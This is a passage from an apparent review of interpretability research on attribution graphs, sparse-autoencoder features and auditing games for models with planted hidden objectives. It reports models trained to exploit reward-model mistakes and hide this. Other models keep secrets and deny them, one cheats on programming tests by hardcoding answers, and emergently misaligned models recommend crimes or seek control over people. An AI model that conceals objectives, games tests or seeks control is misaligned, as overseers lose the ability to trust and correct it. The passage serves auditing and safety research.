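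Another graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line, showed the same "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku use wording that suited "habit" instead. This is the strongest evidence against improvisation, because a model can't write towards an ending it hasn't chosen yet.

Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, Haiku originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line builds naturally towards its last word but no longer rhymes. The injection therefore shows that a planned word can control a line, but the evidence that Haiku chooses its planned word for the rhyme comes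 from the original graph.

The 70% figure doesn't estimate how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They couldn't tell whether Haiku didn't plan in the other half or the transcoder lacked features for the planned words.

### Why "rabbit" could not mean "animal"

Peng and colleagues point out that this argument depends on how specific the feature is. If the "rabbit" feature had been active on all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether Haiku was planning or improvising. A line about a carrot already suggests animals, so a general animal feature at the newline might reflect only the topic. Haiku could still have waited until the end of the line to choose "rabbit" over "horse". The "habit" feature also supports the planning explanation, because the word "habit" has little to do with carrots but rhymes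 with "grab it".

As the previous section explained, steering can work even with a feature that responds to the wrong texts. But here the researchers want to know what Haiku does without intervention. Adding "green" at the newline shows that Haiku can follow a plan placed there. To show that Haiku made its own plan, they need a feature that was active in the ordinary run and actually represented "rabbit".

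The argument holds even if a feature often misses its concept, as long as it rarely activates when the concept is absent. A feature active on only half of all mentions of rabbits would still be informative whenever it was active. Misses are a problem when researchers want to conclude that Haiku did not plan, which is why half of the poems remain unexplained.

Even the "rabbit" feature was not perfectly specific in its effects, since one of the published successes ends with "a timid hare". A feature for rabbits and hares would still support the conclusion much better than one for animals in general.

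The researchers used the features to test the hypothesis as well as to form it, so the features were more than a rough lead. If the transcoder had mixed two concepts in one feature, the intervention would have changed both. The final words Haiku wrote are independent evidence, but a fully independent check would look for the plan without a transcoder.

### Looking for the same plan in open models

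Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment directly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, and an online viewer hosted by Neuronpedia. The library also lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used these tools on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They define planning as having an internal representation of a future word that causes the model both to produce that word later and to write a context that fits it. Being able to predict the word from the activations isn't enough, because a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable outputs but doesn't need a plan.

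Hanna and Ameisen first tried a simpler task than rhyming. The model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" if the planned word is "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. They then looked for planning features, which had to be active on the last token of the prompt and either promote the planned word or have it in five of their ten most activating texts.

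When the researchers switched these features off in cases the model had got right, the correct "an" became less likely. Multiplying the features by five in cases it had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Neither change did much when the correct answer was "a", the more common article. The effects were much weaker when they froze all the other features, which suggests that the planned word influences the article partly through separate features for choosing articles.

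This search could turn up a feature for accounting in general, which might be active on any sentence about financial records. So the features alone are weaker evidence of a planned word than the "rabbit" features were, and the conclusion depends more on the interventions.

When writing couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance. But Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the models wrote the rest of the line to fit a chosen word. They did find some planning of this kind when they steered the models towards planned words in prose, and it increased with model size.

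*Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for rhyme plans with linear probes, which don't need a transcoder. It trained probes on couplets and compared how well they worked at the newline and at the first token of the second line. The probes did not work clearly better at the newline in Qwen3 or Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they did in the largest model tested from each family. This is consistent with planning emerging with scale, although a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

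The most direct challenge comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026). Jacopin applied the position test to four small open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme he tried, steering towards a new rhyme worked at only one position, which was next to the rhyme word, or one token earlier in one case. Steering at the newline had no effect on the rhyme. The new word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

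Jacopin also tried steering at the newline while the models wrote the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word came first in 703, and the rhyme at the end did not change. His last test used whole activations instead of features. He replaced the model's activation at the newline, at every layer, with the activation from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The ending changed to the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

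These results make it unlikely that the small models store a rhyme plan at the newline. They don't refute the claim about Haiku, and Jacopin describes them as a boundary condition. By his estimate, his models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Haiku, and their transcoders had far fewer features. He also chose features by the words they promote, while Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from an actual rhyme. His search could have missed a feature that represents a plan without directly promoting the word, though this doesn't explain the result of the last test.

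One of his controls makes the Haiku result more impressive. Random features also had their largest effect just before the output, though the effect was much smaller. An intervention there affects the next token most directly, so a peak at that position is weak evidence of planning. In Haiku, the only effective position was several tokens earlier, which a direct effect on the output can't explain.

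### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the attribution graph. Haiku said that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

Lindsey and colleagues could describe the addition features unusually well because they could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation on the "=" token for all 10,000 sums. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for numbers ending in particular digits appears as a regular grid.

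The graph had two main routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into "the sum is near 92". The other route computed the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 9 fed into one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which fed into "the sum ends in 5". The routes then combined to give 95, without any step that carried a 1.

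The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs a step like this. Before its threshold, a feature's value is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$, ignoring a constant. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose a single step computes a feature's value by adding a contribution from each number, and the feature is active when that value is positive. The values for 1+4 and 2+3 then have the same total as the values for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs of problems use the same contributions. If a feature for "the sum is 5" were active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which have the wrong sum. A single step therefore can't produce a general sum feature directly from the two numbers. The model first needs features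 for particular combinations, such as a 6 and a 9.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of each group's activations in Haiku.

| Group suppressed | Result for 36+59 |
|---|---|
| Last digit of the first number (6) | Haiku confidently answers 98 |
| Last digit of the second number (9) | Haiku answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size route weakens, the last-digit route stays intact |
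| "6 plus 9" | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| "The sum ends in 95" | Answers spread over a wider range |

The answer 98 has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9+9, as if Haiku had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The more reliable finding is that the two routes can fail separately, which we wouldn't expect if Haiku added by carrying.

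The "6 plus 9" label was based on arithmetic problems, but it also correctly predicted what the feature would do in a bibliography, which was a better test. The feature was active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. Haiku can get the year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so it again has to add numbers ending in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", Haiku changed the year to 1998.

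Even without those problems, features were easy to mislabel. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at ordinary texts, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one meaning "the sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 5 usually came next. That label would have confused a step of the calculation with its result. They expect such errors to be worse for subjects like refusal, where nobody can list every possible input.

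The addition example also shows that a feature can be specific without representing a precise quantity. "The sum is near 92" is vague, but it is a different concept from "the sum ends in 5", and the explanation needs separate features for the two.

### Grouping features by hand

Few features in the graphs match the concepts in the final diagrams one to one. In a prompt that asked for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method handled all the cases they needed.

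The transcoders have the same splitting and absorption problems as the SAEs described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders had even narrower features. To describe "the model deciding to say *during*", a researcher has to combine features that each cover some of the cases.

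Some features in the groups also had unrelated meanings. To explain how the small model knew that Michael Jordan plays basketball, the researchers included a feature that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The other meaning did no harm on a prompt about Jordan. The feature only has to play a clear role on the prompt being studied, which is a weaker requirement than being clean on all text.

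One commenter on Google DeepMind's negative results, in an exchange with the researcher Sam Marks, liked the attribution graph papers partly because they accepted manual adjustment. He took this as a sign that researchers were giving up the idea that SAEs or transcoders recover the model's "true basis". But manual adjustment makes a graph depend on the judgement of the people who made it. Choosing the groups of features before the interventions limits this problem. However, the researchers usually changed whole groups at once and, for each group, used the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so their tests can confirm that a group matters but not that every feature in it belongs there.

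Manual grouping can't recover what the transcoder missed. The graph represents what was missed as error terms, which affect other parts of the graph but can't be traced back any further. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. In another, Haiku refused a malware request that was written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A path through well-understood features can still be real despite large errors elsewhere, but the graph can't rule out other paths.

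Attribution graphs freeze the model's attention patterns, so they don't explain why it attends to particular tokens. Cleaner features wouldn't fix this. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why Haiku attended to it. On multiple-choice questions, the graph shows Haiku copying the letter B, but not how it identified B as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation made many of their graphs essentially useless.

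### Tracing with ordinary neurons

All of this assumes that researchers need learned features. Ameisen and colleagues found the model's own neurons much worse than their transcoders, using a baseline that set every neuron below a certain activation to zero. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that this was the wrong comparison, and that a fairer one would keep the tracing method the same and replace only the transcoder features with neurons.

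Arora and colleagues also argue that many earlier studies chose the wrong activations as their neuron baseline. An MLP computes a large set of internal activations, then mixes them to produce its output. The earlier studies used the mixed output, while Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, where each number passes through its own nonlinear function and is more likely to have a role of its own.

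They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. They measured faithfulness as

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, $C$ is the model with only the chosen neurons intact, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If the full model's preference is 4, the fully averaged model's is 0, and the chosen neurons give 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95.

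Using the internal activations instead of the MLP outputs made the necessary set of neurons about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and averaging out those neurons almost eliminated the preference. SAE features no longer had an advantage. Neurons also require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, because they are already part of the model.

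The researchers then repeated one of Anthropic's best-known examples, in which Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku's "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which helped to activate "say Austin" features. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Arora and colleagues traced a similar question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and found 257 important neurons. They selected 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups that matched Anthropic's. Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

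The individual neurons were often far from clean. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responded mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responded to words ending in "un". A person still had to recognise which neurons belonged together. Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons to interpret easily.

This is good evidence that tracing a simple chain of facts doesn't require clean features, or even learned ones. It doesn't settle whether neurons can replace transcoders in general, because the numerical comparison used SAEs rather than cross-layer transcoders, and the Dallas result depends on a visual match between two hand-made diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues had said that using neurons with the rest of their method could produce useful insights, although they thought the benefits of transcoders outweighed the drawbacks.

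The rhyme case would be a harder test for neurons. A neuron that responds to Houston can help explain how a model gets from Dallas to Texas, because Houston is also in Texas. But to show that a model has already selected "rabbit", researchers would need a set of neurons that together distinguish "rabbit" from other candidate words.

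## Searching for a hidden objective in auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a concealed behaviour or objective, and a second group of investigators tries to work out what it is. The investigators don't know what to look for, unlike the researchers in the Golden Gate Claude and rhyme experiments, who had already chosen a concept or an output to study. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the investigators' conclusion. Researchers measure how useful a tool is by comparing how often investigators succeed with it and without it.

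In principle, this task suits SAEs better than linear probes, because nobody can collect labelled examples of a concept they haven't thought of yet.

### From an odd answer to a hypothesis

Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025, with four teams of people. The model's hidden objective was to exploit the systematic mistakes of reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to score another model's answers during training. The model pursued this objective even when users wouldn't like the result, and concealed that it was doing so.

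*AuditBench* (2026), a later paper that shares some authors with the original, reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This second-hand account doesn't include how much any team relied on SAE features.

Suppose a model suggests putting chocolate in a soup. An investigator with an SAE might list the features that are active on this answer and set aside the ones for food and cooking. One of the remaining features activates most strongly on articles about the mistakes of reward models. The investigator guesses that the model suggested chocolate because it expects a reward model to score it highly. To test this, they look up other mistakes in the articles and check whether the model exploits those in new conversations.

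The feature is only a rough lead here, because the final check doesn't use it. But it has to exist and rank high enough on the list for someone to look at it.

### Searching the training data instead

A simpler method, semantic search, might lead to the same articles. It ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. In the soup example, the investigator could search the model's training data for advice about chocolate in recipes and make the same guess without looking inside the model.

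Marks, who co-wrote the paper on the 2025 game, later wrote that semantic search was a good baseline in that game. He cited it as one of several cases where a simple method did well on a task that had seemed to favour SAEs.

He described two ways to read such a result. One is that the task was less impressive than it looked, so success at it is weaker evidence for SAEs in particular. The other is that interpretability of any kind beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than researchers had believed, which makes the whole field less important. For the auditing game, he thought the second reading was "almost entirely" right, because training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised.

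Linear probes can also expose misleading patterns in a dataset, but he treated them differently because a probe used this way is arguably an interpretability tool itself. He thought this mostly moved the credit from SAEs to another part of interpretability research.

On either reading, the game is weak evidence that investigators need SAEs. But semantic search only works if the investigator has access to the training data and the data contains text that describes the behaviour. Anthropic had put such text there as part of planting the objective. If a developer publishes a model's weights but not its training data, an outsider can train an SAE but can't search the data. And if a model picks up an objective through trial and error, the training data may not describe it, although there may be no usable feature either.

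A researcher who replied to Marks thought SAEs could still help generate hypotheses. He was unsure whether they were better than methods that need less access to the model or avoid the large initial effort of training an SAE. He also thought that methods based only on a model's text might stop being enough in future.

### Features linked to the planted objective

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B to give other researchers a similar model to study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited more of these mistakes, and finally to resist attempts to make it confess. The model also exploited mistakes left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned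 a general objective as well as particular habits.

After the final stage, automated questioning almost never produced a confession. Two methods that had the model write something other than an assistant's reply also failed, although they had sometimes worked on Anthropic's original model.

The researchers then tried a public SAE from the company Goodfire, trained on the ordinary version of Llama. For each feature, they summed its activation on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, across all the prompts from the second stage, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of them, feature 30277, was active on words where the model exploited a mistake, such as by putting a country's population in brackets, using unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. It was also active on the invented documents.

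Feature 30277 is far from clean. In the ordinary Llama model, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and also to text about machine learning. An investigator who saw only a label based on those texts might easily skip it. It is still a promising lead because it is active on both needless decimals and film recommendations, which otherwise look like separate quirks.

But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective when they noticed the connection. They didn't run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

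Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how the hidden objective affected the original model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on that model, using ordinary text and the invented documents but no conversations. In this training text, one feature was active almost only where a document mentioned the fictional study of reward models or the mistakes it described.

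They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as conversations with an assistant, and the feature was active on all 100. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the mistakes.

The feature was active in every conversation, even on text that wasn't about reward models. This activity would count as false alarms if the feature were only a detector of that topic. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model had made the objective part of its character as an assistant, so it represented reward-model mistakes whenever it played that role. This interpretation depends on the feature having responded narrowly in ordinary documents. If it had also responded to chemistry, its activity in every conversation would have been much harder to explain.

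The researchers tested the interpretation by suppressing this feature and others that seemed related to reward-model mistakes.

| Behaviour | Normal rate | Rate with the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling the user to report crimes, after a list of law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote, after the same list | 56% | 0% |

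Nobody had directly trained the model to do the first two, so the results support the idea of a general objective. But the objective did not fully explain every odd answer. When the model recommended chocolate for soup, the graph showed only a weak path from the reward-model features. Stronger paths began at general cooking features, probably because training had also taught the model to mention chocolate in any recipe. Even so, pushing the reward-model features to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables". An investigator who started with the soup and followed only the strongest paths could have missed the objective.

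This study is good evidence about how a planted objective works inside a model. It doesn't test whether the methods can find an unknown objective, because Lindsey and colleagues knew the objective from the start. They left open whether their methods could identify subtler goals that no training document describes so directly.

### Turning evidence into the right answer

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether SAE features helped an investigator identify a model's hidden knowledge. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying knowledge of it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender.

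The investigator was a smaller language model. Its input was one exchange with the secret-keeping model, the output of a tool, and the kind of secret to look for. It had one guess, or five when the secret was the encoded instruction.

An SAE can return hundreds of active features for a short exchange, and many of them are common features with no connection to the secret. To find the informative ones, Cywiński and colleagues gave each feature $f$ a score:

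$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \, \log\left(\frac{1}{d_f}\right)$$

Here $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation on selected tokens of the prompt, and $d_f$ is the fraction of tokens in a large body of text on which it is active. Suppose one feature has an average activation of 5 and is active on half of all tokens, while another has an average activation of 2 and is active on one token in a thousand. Using natural logarithms, the first scores $5 \times 0.69 = 3.5$ and the second $2 \times 6.9 = 13.8$, so the rarer feature ranks higher.

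On ordinary questions, information from SAEs helped the investigator in most settings. So did the logit lens, which shows the next tokens a model would predict from a middle layer. As a control, the researchers extracted the same information from the models before they had learned their secrets. This helped only with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode, and sometimes misled the investigator. The investigator is therefore unlikely to have done better just because it had more text to read.

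Lists of tokens were more useful than feature labels. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the labels were too broad for such specific secrets, and that how useful they were depended heavily on their quality.

The researchers also tested direct attempts to extract the secret. Compared with having no tool, the features still helped extract the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but almost nothing worked for the secret word. The best methods were black-box, meaning they used only the model's input and output text. They had the model continue a partly written conversation, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender.

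Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and the secret may then be absent from its activations. Even a feature that detected the secret perfectly would not help on those refusals.

In these experiments, better evidence often led to more correct guesses. But the investigator was looking for a known type of answer (a word, an instruction or a gender), so it didn't have to work out what kind of problem the model had.

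In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the investigator do that work. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent questioned each model, recorded its observations and then made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

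The SAE tool ran the model on 50 fixed prompts and returned the most active features with their labels. It first removed labels about syntax and low-level patterns, then discarded positions where the remaining labels didn't form a coherent group. Unlike in the soup example, the agent couldn't check which features were active on a strange answer it had just seen.

The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool. (These figures are from the revised paper. They differ slightly from the March 2026 figures because the researchers found an error in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.) The most effective tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, so the agent did not have to. SAEs usually provided only limited evidence.

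The clearest success for SAEs involved a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The features the agent saw included groups about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy until it found the bias. *AuditBench* reports that SAEs made a large difference here, but that other tools did better.

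| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a language model trained to describe activations) | 14 |
| Many varied prompts, with the start of each reply supplied | 15 |
| Many varied pieces of text for the model to continue | 15 |

The features gave the agent a rough lead by pointing to a subject, and the agent then discovered the model's opinion by talking to it. A feature specific to scepticism about AI regulation would have shortened the search, but the agent could succeed without one.

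A similar lead didn't help the agent with another model, which cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the hidden behaviour. The agent still had to come up with the right hypothesis, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't test for that kind of cheating.

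A tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent succeed, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. The gap also affected black-box tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue a piece of text, the agent never did so. When auditing a model that became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent read summaries that described the change directly but mistook it for flattery.

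Noise made the problem worse. The researchers filtered the raw SAE output because it was too long and messy for the agent to use, but the agent still had to decide which features mattered without knowing what it was looking for. Cleaner features and better labels might help, but they wouldn't have fixed the questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same features, since this agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

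### Planted and natural behaviours

How researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, the agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had weaker training against confession, succeeding 51.3% of the time averaged across tools. It did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession, where the average was 22.2%. On these hardest models, 9 of 12 tools did worse than ordinary conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The successful search for views on AI regulation was on a model from the easiest group.

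Planting a behaviour can also leave traces that make interpretability tools look better than they are. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations. The models' activations became biased towards their secrets, and the tools that read activations were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. This advantage largely disappeared when they added ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones.

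*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in models with planted clinical biases. Among the models with a gender bias, one interpretability tool tended to detect less of the bias in those that kept more of their original quality as chatbots (correlation −0.40). The tool was not an SAE, but the result suggests that planting a behaviour crudely can make it easier to detect.

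Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, which avoids the traces that planting can leave behind. They changed parts of a prompt to find out what had caused a behaviour, then asked AI agents to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with interpretability tools that read the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. However, predicting the effect of a changed prompt is a different task from finding a hidden objective.

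## Features in developers' investigations of their own models

Developers also use SAE features to investigate behaviour that nobody planted as a test. Unlike in an auditing game, there is no known answer to check against, so a feature's value depends on what it adds to other evidence, such as the model's own output. Most of this work comes from OpenAI and Anthropic studying their own models, and outsiders can't repeat it directly because they can't access the activations.

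### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect when they finetuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

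To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each model 44 questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts.

The training data and the resulting behaviour seem to involve different concepts, so someone worried about bad car advice would have little reason to train a linear probe for general malice. With an SAE, the researchers could compare the finetuned model with the original across millions of features without choosing a concept first.

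### Ranking features by how much they change

The OpenAI team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, which had not yet had any chat training. They then ran the evaluation conversations through the chat model before and after finetuning. For each feature $j$, they calculated

$$\Delta_j = \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{before}}$$

where $\bar{z}_j$ is the feature's average activation over all the tokens. This is called model diffing. A feature that averages 5 both times scores 0, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.5. The subtraction therefore removes many of the common, uninformative features that cluttered the lists in the auditing experiments.

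The researchers averaged this change over nine misaligned models and numbered the features by rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

Because a large increase doesn't show that a feature causes anything, the team steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, tried 15 strengths for each, and used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They ended up with ten features, of which #10 had the strongest effect.

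The researchers chose the features by their effects and only then worked out what each one represented. They also repeated the ranking using only the finetuning data, to see whether someone who didn't know about the misalignment could have found the same features.

| Feature, numbered by rank on the evaluation questions | Label | Rank on the finetuning data |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | 58 |
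| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | 73 |
| #249 | Understatement | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing review | 316 |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Below 1,000 |
| #340 | "What not to do" | 795 |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 573 |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Below 1,000 |

Using the results on the finetuning data, an investigator could have found the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features by reading the labels of the top 100 features. They would still have needed to test the model's behaviour to find out which of the 100 mattered.

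Feature #10 is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents, and on offensive passages and jailbreaks in chat logs. Wang and colleagues tested the feature on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones. Its peak activation separated jailbreaks that ask the model to play a rule-breaking character from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second figure is good evidence that the feature represents a type of character and doesn't just respond to any attempt to get round the rules.

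The label is still approximate. One of the feature's strongest examples is a news report about an award for sexist remarks, and the highest activations within a passage are often on words with no obvious link to a toxic character. Other labels in the table are too broad to suggest a connection with malice. One feature is labelled "miscellaneous fiction and narration", and an investigator who chose features by label would probably have skipped it.

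### Steering, detection and retraining

Steering the original GPT-4o towards #10, the toxic persona feature, made it misaligned. When a user offered to grant it one wish, for example, the steered model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the finetuned models away from this feature suppressed their misalignment. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas the satire feature did increase them.

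*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) independently supports this result. The researchers compared SAE features before and after finetuning in four open-weight models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features for safety and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

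According to Wang and colleagues, this happens because a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from its original training text. Finetuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, because that makes bad advice more likely, and the model also takes on the character's other habits.

They tested part of this explanation by steering the original model towards #10 and measuring how well it predicted each finetuning dataset. Its predictions improved on every bad-advice dataset and got worse on almost every good-advice one. Strengthening the feature therefore directly reduces the loss when finetuning on bad advice. The change in prediction error also helped to distinguish bad advice from good. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 examples.

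The explanation depends on how specific #10 is, as it did with the "rabbit" feature. If #10 tracked harmful text in general, its increase after finetuning would only confirm that the model was now writing harmful text. The comparison between types of jailbreak supports the claim that #10 represents a character. So does a result that doesn't rely on an SAE. When the team rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, the model sometimes mentioned in its written reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" or another persona that ignores the rules.

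The change in #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the advice and code datasets. But the researchers had used nine of those misaligned models to rank the features, so the test was not fully independent.

The more useful result came from training on mixtures of good and bad data. When only 5% of the code or health advice was bad, feature #10 rose substantially but the misalignment score stayed at 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests also had a raised level of feature #10 while scoring 0% for misalignment.

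In other behavioural tests, the cheating model was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more likely to remove safety checks. In the data mixtures, scores on a test for insecure code also began to rise before broad misalignment appeared. The feature gave a warning that the 44 questions did not, but a wider set of questions might have.

An alarm based only on #10 would also miss some cases. Some models finetuned on text written by people gave misaligned answers without much increase in #10. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, because these models were also partly incoherent, but a developer would still want to know about it.

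The researchers reversed the misalignment without using features. They took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but feature #10 did not return to its original level, and this model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. The feature may have been detecting a change that the misalignment score no longer showed.

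Wang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues had also found a direction with a similar effect, using a simpler method: they took the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them more aligned. Unlike an SAE, this method requires examples of the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress more quickly than simpler approaches, but they don't give figures for this.

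They also acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit, because they already knew about the behaviour, a language model could grade it, and the finetuning was short and narrow. They produced most of these models for research, so the study described a risk and did not settle whether to release a product. The data-mixing experiment is enough to support the study's advice to check the data used near the end of training, even without the features.

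### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

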